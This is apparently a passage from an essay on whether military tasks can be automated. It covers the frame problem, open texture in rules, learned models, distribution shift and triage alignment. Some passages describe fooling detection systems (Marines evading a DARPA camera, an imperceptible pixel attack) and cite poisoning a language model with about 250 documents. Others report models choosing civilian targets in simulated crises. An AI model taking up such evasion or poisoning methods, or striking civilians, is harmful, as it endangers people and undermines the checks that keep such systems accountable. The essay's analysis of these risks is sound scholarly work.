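Shooting down an incoming missile is easy to automate by all of these tests, which is why the Phalanx gun could do it with the computers of 1980. Defending against other missiles can be harder. The Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme of the 1980s, aimed to shoot down Soviet ballistic missiles, partly from space. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. The designers could not know before the battle how the warheads and decoys would behave, and they could not test the system under realistic conditions. During the Vietnam War, programmers had repaired military software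 in the field, leaving debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

The goal was as clear as it is for Phalanx, but the data were missing. Defences such as Patriot and Israel's Arrow have since shot down ballistic missiles in combat, though in much smaller attacks than the one Parnas considered.

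The tests give different answers for imagery. The codifying rule suggests that recognising images will be hard to automate, because nobody can write a rule that picks out every tank in every photograph. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence did list images among the things algorithms handled less well, but it acknowledged that machines increasingly outperformed people at recognising them. Goldfarb and Lindsay's approach explains this success better, since armies have huge numbers of pictures that people can label.

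Even a large number of pictures may be too few. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses software trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would make less than ten hours of film, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon. The comparison is a little unfair, because carefully chosen stills can vary much more than consecutive frames of film. Whether the pictures are adequate depends on whether they include snow, smoke, netting and the enemy's latest decoys.

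Pictures can also be correct while the records attached to them are wrong. In the 2026 war against Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab that had once been part of a military compound. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* treats the strike as a failure of information, because the school had been clearly separate from the compound for at least a decade. Software that outlines buildings perfectly does not help if the target list still labels a school as part of a military compound.

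With supplies, the disagreement is reversed. "Take this load to that company" is easy to state, and anyone can check whether the load arrived. Goldfarb and Lindsay give logistics as their example of a task suited to machines. Yet data that suit a depot or a motorway may be useless for the last few kilometres. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* illustrated this in 2019 with the example of applying Tesla's recordings of people driving cars to soldiers driving tanks on a battlefield. Ordering spare parts therefore looks much like civilian business, but delivering them under fire does not, even though both count as logistics.

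In Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme, that final delivery counts as risky automation, along with targeting errors. This seems too harsh. A robot that drives into a ditch loses some water and ammunition, while a weapon that misidentifies its target may kill the soldiers it was meant to protect. The scheme doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, and an army may reasonably automate a task its machines do badly if failure does little harm and the alternative is sending a driver.

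By both tests, the building is still a job for people. Even here, the scheme of data and judgement leaves out a physical difficulty that the ministry noticed, since a robot with perfect information and clear orders would still have to get through the door.

### Which predictions have held?

Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that dull, repeatable office work would suit automation has held up well. Wood and colleagues describe GAMECHANGER, which searches the Pentagon's policies, and PANDA, which helps the US Air Force predict maintenance problems. The German armed forces use a search and writing tool called iFinder.

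Some combat tasks have been easier to automate. The German company Helsing had its Centaur software fly a Saab Gripen E fighter in an air-combat test against a piloted Gripen, with a person aboard to supervise. One supervised test doesn't show how the software would perform in a war. Helsing reports that the software can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. Simulation can make up for the rarity of real air battles when engineers know the physics and can easily score who won. It is much less useful for predicting what a frightened family will do when soldiers enter their house.

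The claim that AI makes people more important is harder to test. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says that models such as Anthropic's Claude, working inside the American targeting system Maven, help turn surveillance data into target packages. Work that once took a large staff weeks now takes fewer people minutes. This seems to count against Lindsay's prediction that armies using AI will rely more on people, though the commentary does not count the engineers and contractors who keep the system running.

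Human judgement can also become more important while the number of staff falls. If ten officers now approve what a hundred used to prepare, each officer's judgement may matter more. Goldfarb and Lindsay also allowed that authority could become concentrated at the top when people can make the necessary judgements in advance. Their theory is therefore compatible with either more staff or fewer, which makes it less informative than it first appears. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, argues more cautiously that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking across a network of people and machines.

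The theory also predicts that enemies will attack an army's data and its ability to agree, and that wars will drag on as a result. Wood and colleagues cite research showing that as few as 250 pieces of poisoned data can compromise a language model, so attacks on data are possible. The war in Ukraine has been long, but so many other factors have prolonged it that its length is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

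General-purpose models challenge the theory further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) identifies the spread of modern AI into a wider set of military settings as the urgent change, since earlier autonomous weapons were more bounded. These models have broad background knowledge and often need few or no examples of a new task. That relaxes two of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's conditions, the large set of examples and the absence of common-sense reasoning. The need for stable conditions remains, and the ability to write well does not enable a model to do physical tasks such as climbing a ladder.

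This pressure matters most for judgement. Lindsay replied in 2023 that systems such as ChatGPT also work by prediction and that judgement remains a human task. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues similarly that a language model's "judgment" is a statistical estimate of which words come next and reflects no values or goals of the model's own.

How a model produces an answer doesn't settle how useful the answer is. A commander can write, in ordinary language, that saving a bridge matters more than speed and that a nearby village must not come under fire. A general-purpose model can then apply those priorities to situations the commander never listed. The values are still the commander's, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would insist, but unlike older software, the model may not need an explicit instruction for each kind of case. If it applies the priorities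 reliably, people can make far more of the judgements in advance, and by Goldfarb and Lindsay's own argument, this makes automation possible.

In remarks published by Georgia Tech, his university, about the 2022 article, Lindsay asked when people would automate judgement, or whether parts of it could never be automated. Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee that the person exercises judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two opposite worries about decision-support software, that people will rely too much on its recommendations (*automation bias*) or distrust them too soon (*algorithm aversion*).

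Much of this dispute comes from using "AI" to mean very different systems. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of military system may not apply to another, so critics should name the system they mean. Parnas's worry about software that nobody can test before the battle applies to a missile shield but hardly to a search tool for Pentagon policies. Language models' tendency to invent facts is a serious problem in an intelligence summary but is irrelevant to Phalanx, which doesn't generate text.

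## Can context be written down as rules?

The case for keeping people in infantry work and in command relies heavily on context. Several philosophers and social scientists have argued that nobody can write context down completely, though most of them were thinking about language, law or office machines and not about soldiers. Combined and applied to a military machine, their arguments go like this:

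1. The right action often depends on context. A man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from someone else.
2. A machine that works by explicit rules can take account of a fact only if some rule makes that fact count.
3. Almost any fact can matter in some situation, so nobody can list the relevant ones in advance.
4. Adding rules for picking out the relevant facts doesn't solve this, because the machine needs further rules to recognise when to apply them.
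5. The words in the rules have unsettled edges, so a rule can leave a case open even when the machine has all the facts.
6. Part of the context comes into being only as people act, so nobody could have recorded it beforehand.
7. Therefore no finite list of rules, written in advance, settles what to do in every case.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, went much further in a 2025 essay, arguing that AI does not understand context and that strategy is one of the domains "machines cannot enter". The seven steps are a good reason to distrust a machine that runs on written rules, but they don't show that every machine must fail.

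### Finding the facts that matter

The worry about relevant facts began as a narrow technical problem. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that to describe the effects of an action in formal logic, they also had to describe everything the action did not change. They called this the *frame problem*.

Suppose a program has one formula for painting an object and another for moving it. If someone paints a red box blue and then carries it into the garden, a person can conclude that there is a blue box in the garden, but the program can derive only that the box is in the garden, because its formulas don't rule out that moving a box changes its colour. Programmers can add a formula for each property that an action doesn't affect, but with *M* actions and *N* properties they need almost *M* × *N* of these formulas, or close to 50,000 for 100 actions and 500 properties.

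According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved this version. They use a default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this rule because it never lets a new premise cancel an old conclusion, so they developed logics that do.

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a story about three robots to describe a wider problem. Each robot needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot has that fact in its memory but never worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. The designers build the second robot to work out all the side effects of its plans. It has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working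 on its next proof, when the bomb explodes. The third robot can label side effects as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

Better information would not have saved the robots. Dennett imagines giving the second robot the exact probability of every effect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon. The robot would still have to find that figure in time among many irrelevant ones, such as the probability that the wheels will make noise or that no elephants are present.

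An intelligent system has to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first, and what it can safely ignore depends on its task. For example, a parked lorry is an obstacle to a driver, cover to a rifleman and a possible bomb to a sentry.

One early remedy was to give programs a stock of typical scenes, each with a list of things to check and assume. Soldiers learn something similar when they practise a drill for an ambush. Dennett thought such programs did well when events resembled the stored scenes but recovered badly if they started with the wrong scene. An enemy who knows the drill will try to cause that mistake.

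The best-known attempt to write down common sense is Cyc, begun in 1984. Gryz, in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, calls its results rather unimpressive for the huge resources it used. One disappointing project can't prove that common sense is impossible to write down, but an army would be unwise to count on doing so for a battlefield.

### Rules for applying rules

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compared a rule to a signpost. A walker has to know whether to go the way the sign points or the opposite way, and nothing on the post explains which. Someone could put up a second sign explaining how to read the first, but the walker would have to know how to read that one too. An army has the same difficulty when it issues instructions for interpreting its orders.

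Wittgenstein thought the puzzle rested on a misunderstanding, because people can grasp a rule without interpreting it. He therefore did not conclude that rules never settle anything. People learn to follow signposts through training, among others who use them regularly, and they usually follow them without stopping to interpret them. A signpost is good enough if it works in normal circumstances. He said that following a rule is like obeying an order, which people also learn through training.

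The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the regress to argue against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people can stop asking for rules because they are already in a situation, with a body, needs and purposes that make some things stand out. A computer isn't in a situation, so its programmers have to supply one through rules. To interpret a knife, for example, a program must establish whether the setting is domestic, medical or a fight. It could recognise a kitchen by the objects in it, but it would need a broader context to know which objects count, and more features and rules to recognise that context.

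The regress would end if some objects always had the same meaning, as certain markings do for fish in the mating season. Dreyfus found no such objects in human life. A military uniform comes close, but the person wearing it may have stolen it.

His argument depends on the premise that computers can deal with a situation only through rules about fixed features. He was criticising programs that received all their knowledge ready-made from programmers. He left open whether a machine could start like a child and learn, though he clearly doubted it.

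### Words with unsettled edges

A machine that had found every relevant fact would still have to decide whether the words of its rule covered them. In a 1958 passage reproduced in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that a rule against taking vehicles into a park plainly forbids a car, but asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. A general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones. Hart called this *open texture* in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

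Longer definitions reduce the doubt but can't remove it, because they also consist of general words. Hart also argued that legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, in which case a dictionary can't settle whether the ban should cover the toy.

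Hart's opponent, Lon Fuller, thought that even the core was unreliable. He imagined people who wanted to set up a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but whoever made the rule probably didn't want to keep it out. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

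Hart's more moderate view fits everyday experience better, since drivers rarely have to wonder whether a car is a vehicle. Hart thought that fixed rules work where one feature nearly always outweighs everything else, and that vaguer standards such as "reasonable care" are better where circumstances vary too much for that. This helps explain why Phalanx can follow fixed rules. When an object is flying very fast at a warship, its speed and heading outweigh almost everything else. In a town, whether someone is holding a gun is a much less reliable guide to whether they are an enemy.

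### Plans, and context that people create

Plans and instructions have a similar limit, because people write them before the situation arises. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) studied this by filming people at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto as they tried to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system assumed a plan for each job and matched users' actions to it. But it could detect only a few actions, such as the press of a button, so it sometimes carried on as normal when users had misunderstood an instruction.

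The anthropologist Lucy Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action but do not determine it. Buteau, in *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, quotes her example of a canoeist planning a route through rapids. The plan can't get the canoe through, but it helps the canoeist get into a good position to use their skill when the water does something unexpected. A plan for clearing a house works similarly. It can assign each soldier a corner to cover, but it can't decide in advance what they will do if they find a family asleep behind the door.

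In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), Dourish applied this kind of criticism to devices that respond to their surroundings. Designers of these devices usually treated context as information to store, such as the time, the location and the people nearby. Dourish identified four assumptions behind that approach and proposed an alternative to each.

| Context as stored information | Context as something produced in the activity |
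|---|---|
| Context is a kind of information | Context is a relation: a fact is context only for a particular activity |
| Designers can define it in advance | What counts as context changes as the activity goes on |
| The same features matter every time | What matters is particular to each occasion |
| The activity takes place within it | The activity produces and maintains it |

Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint shouts at a man to stop. A step forward meant little before the shout, but now it looks like defiance, though the man may be deaf or may not understand the soldier's language. No sensor could have recorded that meaning a minute earlier, because the soldier created it by shouting.

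This is a serious objection to a machine that only consults a database of places and faces, however detailed, but a weaker one to machines in general. Dourish was writing for designers and wanted them to build different systems. A robot that could shout a warning, wait and watch the response would also help produce the context.

### A child with a gun

The UK Ministry of Defence gives the case of a child who has picked up a gun during an assault. An engineer programming a robot for this case might start with a simple rule and fix it as problems appear.

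| Rule | Facts that defeat it |
|---|---|
| Treat anyone holding a gun as a combatant | A boy has picked up a dead fighter's rifle; a shopkeeper is guarding the shop |
| Make an exception for anyone shorter than 150 centimetres | An adult fighter is kneeling; a tall boy of thirteen is only curious |
| Fire only at someone who is aiming a gun at people | The boy points the rifle at the soldiers as if it were a toy; a fighter is carrying a machine gun to a new position and isn't aiming it at anyone |
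| Hold fire if the gun has no magazine or the person is holding it awkwardly | There is still a round in the chamber; a trained fighter has injured a hand |

These rules still leave out much of what a soldier might notice, such as a woman on the stairs screaming a name, a school bag on the floor, or shots that came from the same window a moment ago. The engineer could add a rule for each, but the same fact can support opposite conclusions. A dead fighter beside the boy may mean that the boy has just picked up the gun, or that the two were fighting together. Knowing whether the firing continued after the man fell would help, but perhaps nobody noticed.

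The rule's wording can also be ambiguous. If the boy swings the rifle round by its strap so that the barrel passes across the soldiers, it isn't clear whether that counts as aiming. The engineer may also not have decided whether the rule should treat children differently from adults. The law of war doesn't forbid soldiers to shoot back at a child who is shooting at them, but an army may want them to take more risks before they do so than they would with an adult.

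A robot could make part of this problem easier. A soldier who waits two seconds to be sure may die, so soldiers have a reason to fire early. An army could accept losing a robot, so it could program one to fire only at someone who has already fired. Although the robot would understand the scene no better, this rule needs much less context and would spare most children who had merely picked up a gun. But it would also let a fighter carry a machine gun past the robot and use it on the platoon behind.

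### A soldier who gives up

Surrender looks easier to codify, because people who surrender want the enemy to recognise what they are doing. Article 41 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that the person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. A programmer might try these rules:

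- Someone who raises both empty hands has surrendered.
- Someone who shows a white flag has surrendered.
- Someone who is holding a weapon has not surrendered.
- Someone who runs away after surrendering is trying to escape.

A man with a broken arm can raise only one hand, while a man climbing out of a trench may have both hands in the air without intending to surrender. One soldier may wave a white cloth while others in the same trench, who haven't agreed to give up, keep firing. A soldier holding a rifle by the barrel may be handing it over. If a shell lands nearby, someone who has surrendered may run for a ditch and appear to be escaping.

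The same article protects people whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, and who may be unable to make any signal. A man lying still may be unconscious, or he may be waiting with a grenade. Some fighters pretend to surrender so that they can attack, which is a war crime. A fixed rule makes this deception easier once they know which signs of surrender the machine is programmed to detect.

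The word "clearly" also has an open texture. A signal may be clear to a soldier twenty metres away but invisible to a drone's camera at dusk. However much detail the rules give about arms and flags, the programmer still has to decide how far to resolve doubt in favour of the person who may be surrendering, and how far in favour of the soldiers who have to approach.

Armies can make surrender easier to recognise by creating a convention for it. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft dropped leaflets telling Iraqi soldiers who wanted to surrender to remove the magazine from their rifle, sling the rifle over the left shoulder with the muzzle down, raise both arms and approach slowly. A machine could check for most of these steps. But someone who never saw the leaflet has the same right to surrender, so the army can't treat everyone who surrenders another way as still fighting. Russian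 soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian ground robots, but people were watching through the robots' cameras.

### Does it follow that no machine can cope?

Both cases support the claim that no finite list of rules covers everything. Concluding that no machine can cope also requires assuming that machines can work only from such a list and that coping means getting every case right, and both assumptions are doubtful.

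Every computer program is a finite list of instructions, but those instructions don't have to describe the things the program deals with. Software that learns from examples follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of those rules is about children or guns. Dreyfus drew a similar distinction for people, whose bodies obey the laws of physics even if no set of rules describes how they behave.

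One of his forecasts is good evidence against the stronger claim. In 1972 he thought further progress towards a machine that could take dictation was unlikely, because people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. He was right that context affects what people hear, and nobody has written down a complete set of rules for it, but phones can now take dictation. Dictation is more forgiving than a gunfight, though, since the speaker wants the machine to understand and a wrong word usually does little harm.

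People don't get every case right either. Dennett called the frame problem everyone's problem and pointed out that very intelligent people overlook obvious flaws in their plans. The Rangers in Khowst fired at the wrong place even though they had several reports that seemed to agree. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's systems showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending.

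The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to this appeal to human error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, admitting that people take shortcuts doesn't explain how they decide what to consider and what to leave out. This is a fair complaint about theories of the mind, but the encyclopedia also notes that researchers who only want to build more useful programs don't have to answer it. An army needs to know how often a machine mistakes a surrender for an attack, compared with tired soldiers in the same conditions. It could learn some of that from staged surrenders with blank ammunition, without settling whether the machine "understands" anything.

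Armies already write down a good deal of context as rules. They issue *rules of engagement*, orders that set out when soldiers may use force. British soldiers in Northern Ireland carried theirs on a yellow card. Under the 1980 version, they normally had to give a warning before opening fire. They could shoot someone who was doing or about to do something likely to endanger life, but only if there was no other way to prevent the danger. The card ruled out many shootings in advance, but each soldier still had to judge what was likely to endanger life and whether there was another way to prevent it.

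Hart thought that every legal system makes a compromise of this kind, setting firm rules for familiar cases and leaving some choices until the facts are known. An army could try the same with a robot by having it apply the rules in plain cases and ask a person about doubtful ones, as a private might ask a sergeant. But the robot would have to recognise which cases are doubtful, and it might not ask about the boy with the rifle, because his case looks plain under a rule about people holding guns.

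## Can a machine learn context instead?

The case against written rules is weaker if developers don't have to write them. Wood and colleagues describe a change in how developers build decision-support systems, software that sorts information or proposes options for a person to decide on. From the 1970s, developers built these systems around intricate decision trees and added expert knowledge by hand. With machine learning, they can instead train a system on large amounts of data, and it picks up patterns that nobody has spelled out.

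Learning from examples undermines the claim that a machine can take a fact into account only if a rule makes it count. A programmer who never thought of school bags can't write a rule about one lying near a boy with a rifle, but a model that has learned from millions of pictures and stories may still give the bag some weight.

### What broad training supplies

A large language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers in the model so that the right word becomes more likely next time. People in stories who drop a glass tend to sweep up the pieces or cut a foot, so a model has to learn something about glass, floors and feet to predict such stories well. Developers also train many models on pictures, then on examples of good answers and on tasks a computer can mark.

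The result is a usable form of the common sense that Cyc's programmers spent decades trying to write down. If someone describes Dennett's robot to a current model, its answer will include the fact that pulling out the wagon brings the bomb along too, and will leave out irrelevant facts such as the colour of the walls. The story is famous and probably appears in the training text, but the model should also be able to handle a new version with a pram and a wasps' nest.

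By late 2026, general-purpose models can discuss photographs, follow orders in ordinary language and often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that these models suit battlefield management partly because they can interpret goals that nobody programmed in advance.

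Multimodal language models can even steer drones. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), a team at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud had models approach, track and search for targets in simulators and with real drones. The most advanced models succeeded most often, but they responded so slowly that they lost moving targets. The team then trained a much smaller model on drone data made from public images. This task-specific training raised its success rate in simulation from 0 to 31 per cent, and in real flight it beat the advanced models despite their broader knowledge.

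All this refutes the claim that a machine can't handle context unless people write it down first. Whether a trained model handles context well enough in war depends on what it could learn from and how the enemy responds.

### Too few examples of war

In 2018 Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told C4ISRNET that the successes of machine learning depended on enormous amounts of clean data. A developer can collect a million pictures of cats and a million of dogs, but "that is not going to happen on the battlefield". To teach robots to move through a ruined city, the army would have to gather its own data on tunnels, manholes, craters and rubble.

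The shortage persists in some areas. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a system that uses drone video and wearable sensors to help medics assess casualties from a distance. The developers had no realistic heart and breathing data from injured people, so they modified existing recordings to imitate injury. The system recognised people's actions with 85.7 per cent accuracy on the project's own recordings. Recognising actions falls far short of judging how badly someone is bleeding, and the developers accept that the system is of limited use on a battlefield for now.

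Even a huge archive can cover some situations much better than others. Drones over Ukraine have filmed a great many vehicles and soldiers in the open, but much less of what happens inside houses. Records also show what soldiers did, but rarely what would have happened if they had held their fire. A model trained on such records may copy a platoon's habits without learning which of them were mistakes.

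Broad training partly makes up for missing military data. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested general-purpose models on target-recognition images without training them for that task. On one set of images, GPT-4o scored 58, while CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text, scored 5. GPT-4o reached 63 when it reasoned step by step and chose from a fixed set of answers. The models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities, but they show that a model can recognise some military objects without a specialised archive.

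### When the surroundings change

A model trained on plenty of data can still fail when the conditions it meets in use differ from those it was trained on, a difference called *distribution shift*. Training reinforces any pattern that helps the model tell the examples apart, including incidental details of how the pictures were taken. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stand among trees, the model may learn to treat leaves as evidence of a tank.

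*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a less obvious failure, in which developers train a weapon on data from many climates but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time they adjust it to improve its test results, they fit it more closely to Europe, and it may get worse in the tropics even though its training data covered them. The army may not notice until it fights there, because nobody can reliably tell why such a model gave a particular answer.

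Retraining a model to learn a new skill can make it lose an old one, a risk the UK Ministry of Defence warned of in 2018 as "catastrophic forgetting". An army that hastily retrained its forest model for the desert would have to test it in the forest again.

General-purpose models have been trained on pictures of deserts, so they are less likely to make the crudest of these mistakes. But wars also produce things nobody has photographed before. In 2024 Russian crews began covering tanks with large sheds of welded metal to protect them from drones, and a model trained before then had no examples of them. Soldiers hadn't seen them either, but they could work out from the tracks and the gun barrel what was underneath. A good current model might do the same. Pictures of improvised vehicles made after the model's training ended would be an easy way to test this.

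### An enemy who studies the model

Unlike terrain, an enemy can look for the conditions under which a model fails and create them on purpose. US Marines did this in a trial that Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people as part of a programme called Squad X, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Its engineers spent six days with the Marines improving the system.

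In Business Insider's retelling, eight of the Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and made a game of trying to get close enough to touch it without being noticed. The system failed to detect two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who crept up under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and one who walked behind branches from a fir tree.

Presumably the detector had learned what people look like when they walk, and a somersaulting Marine looks different. A human sentry would have found the box suspicious because boxes don't normally move. Still, this was one informal game, played before 2023 against a specialised detector without the broad knowledge of today's models, so it is poor evidence about what would fool a model in 2026. The Marines' method is more instructive. They watched the machine for a few days and then did something it hadn't seen, and an enemy would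 have months to do the same.

Some tricks that people can't see still fool a program. The UK Ministry of Defence described a program that was 57.7 per cent confident that a picture showed a panda. After an attacker changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, the program was 99.3 per cent confident that the animal was a gibbon. The ministry noted that such attacks depend on access to the input and knowledge of the algorithm or its training data. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may get some of that knowledge.

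The law gives limited protection against deception. It forbids perfidy. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* gives the examples of soldiers who feign surrender or misuse the red cross to betray an enemy's trust. Ordinary camouflage and decoys are lawful, so armies should expect many of them.

Newer tests suggest that models have become much harder to fool in some ways. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared people with 19 models at telling real portraits from artificial ones. Each model saw four labelled examples and then judged 198 pictures, one at a time. In June 2026, the best models did about as well as adults in their twenties and thirties. About four weeks later, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did better than those adults. But the makers of the portraits had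 not studied these models to learn how to deceive them.

Models can still mistake harmless objects for hostile ones when the two look alike. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three small models directed the defence against hostile drones in 240 simulated games, with birds and civilian drones as decoys. The models almost never went after birds, which were recognisable by their wings. They went after civilian drones far more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 134 times in 80 games. Larger models might do better, but a quadcopter carrying a camera can look very much like one carrying a grenade.

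One defence is to use several kinds of sensor. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) runs a separate detector on each kind of image and accepts a target when at least two of them agree. Each detector responds to different physical properties, so they rarely make the same false detection. A dummy tank that looks right to an ordinary camera may have the wrong temperature, although the enemy can counter this by putting a heater in it. The ministry predicted in 2018 that machines would start to use cross-checks like these to test for deception.

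### Facts that no sensor holds

Sometimes a clear picture lacks the fact that matters, even though nobody is hiding anything. *HumblePRM* (2026), which tries to get models to hold back when an image is ambiguous, includes a photograph of two men in suits aiming rifles down an alley, who may be actors. Another shows a consumer drone with a wired module and a red digital display underneath, which could be a hobbyist's sensor or the timer of a bomb. Nothing visible in either image settles the question, so a sharper camera or more training pictures wouldn't help. Someone has to get information from outside the image, such as whether a film crew is working in the area.

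Soldiers who have patrolled a district for two months know many facts of this kind. They may know that one shopkeeper fires into the air at weddings, or that the men who gather at dawn are waiting for a bus. They can tell a general-purpose model these things in ordinary language, which is an advantage over older software. But they have to think of mentioning the shopkeeper before he fires. Whoever briefs the model therefore faces the old difficulty of listing the relevant facts in advance. A newly arrived platoon has the same difficulty and relies on the same sort of briefing.

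A model that lacks the deciding fact can still do the right thing if it recognises the gap and waits or asks. This depends on *calibration*, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 90 per cent confident, it is right about nine times in ten. In the portrait test, the best models were better than young adults at spotting fakes but worse calibrated. This is a serious weakness in a robot meant to refer doubtful cases to a person.

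### When people disagree about the goal

Learning also needs a standard for right answers. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers usually align decision-support software with established facts or with the consensus of trusted experts. This works where the experts agree, but they often disagree in *triage*, the sorting of casualties to decide who is treated first.

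DARPA's In the Moment programme addresses this by modelling the priorities of individual people. According to DARPA (2023), programme manager Matt Turek expected difficult triage decisions to need approaches that do not rely primarily on training. Kitware, one of the contractors, explains its method in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). A language model scores each option against several human priorities, and a separate statistical formula then makes the recommendation. The system can adapt to a particular medic from a few examples of that medic's choices.

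McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested whether medics would trust such a system. They recruited 75 American military medical staff, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured how far each participant would:

- rank patients by their moral responsibility for what had happened;
- favour members of their own unit;
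- put their own safety first;
- look for more casualties instead of staying with the ones they had.

The participants then saw triage decisions from AI systems that matched their own priorities to different degrees, and rated how much they trusted each one. They tended to trust closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants who were willing to delegate had to choose between a matched system and an unadapted one, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

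Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials in October 2025, at Colchester and Brize Norton. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the design but gives no results.

The American results show that software can imitate a particular medic's priorities and that medics tend to prefer software with priorities like their own. They don't show that more patients would survive, and they can't determine whose priorities the software should have. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. Software that accurately imitated a medic who favours comrades over equally or more badly wounded enemies would therefore prioritise patients unlawfully.

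According to Kitware, the programme's second phase concerns cybersecurity, and DARPA wants it to raise the share of decisions people delegate from 60 to 85 per cent. More delegation is an odd goal by itself, because people may trust a system that shares their mistakes.

### Tests of legal judgement

Models do fairly well when a request is plainly illegal. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models requests that explicitly broke the laws of war. Most refused, though some explained their refusals more clearly and consistently than others.

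Contested cases are harder to test. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) is a set of multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war and military doctrine. One describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians but bring a significant military advantage, and asks what mainly limits it. The correct option restates the rule of proportionality, under which the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the advantage and the attackers must take feasible precautions. An officer would have to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive for this particular target. The question doesn't test that judgment, so a model could answer every question of this kind correctly and still make bad decisions.

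*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three models by having them choose targets during simulated crises. Across 90 simulations, all three chose some civilian targets. Their averages ranged from 0.90 to 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, so the choice of model made a large difference. These models are now old, and the figures would be more informative if compared with the choices of human officers facing the same crises.

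Better comparisons between models and people come from civilian law. *LexGenius* (2025) compared twelve models with human legal experts and found the models weaker, particularly in cases that required trade-offs between values. The models could state legal principles but tended to avoid difficult judgements.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared how people and models judge what is reasonable, a standard with no agreed definition and no single correct answer. Its 25 questions included how many minutes a typical police traffic stop should take and how many days a government may detain an immigrant before deportation. About half of the 500 people gave the quantity they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the one they considered ideal. Each of the 26 models gave a reasonable quantity 20 times for each question. The models' answers broadly tracked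 the human ones.

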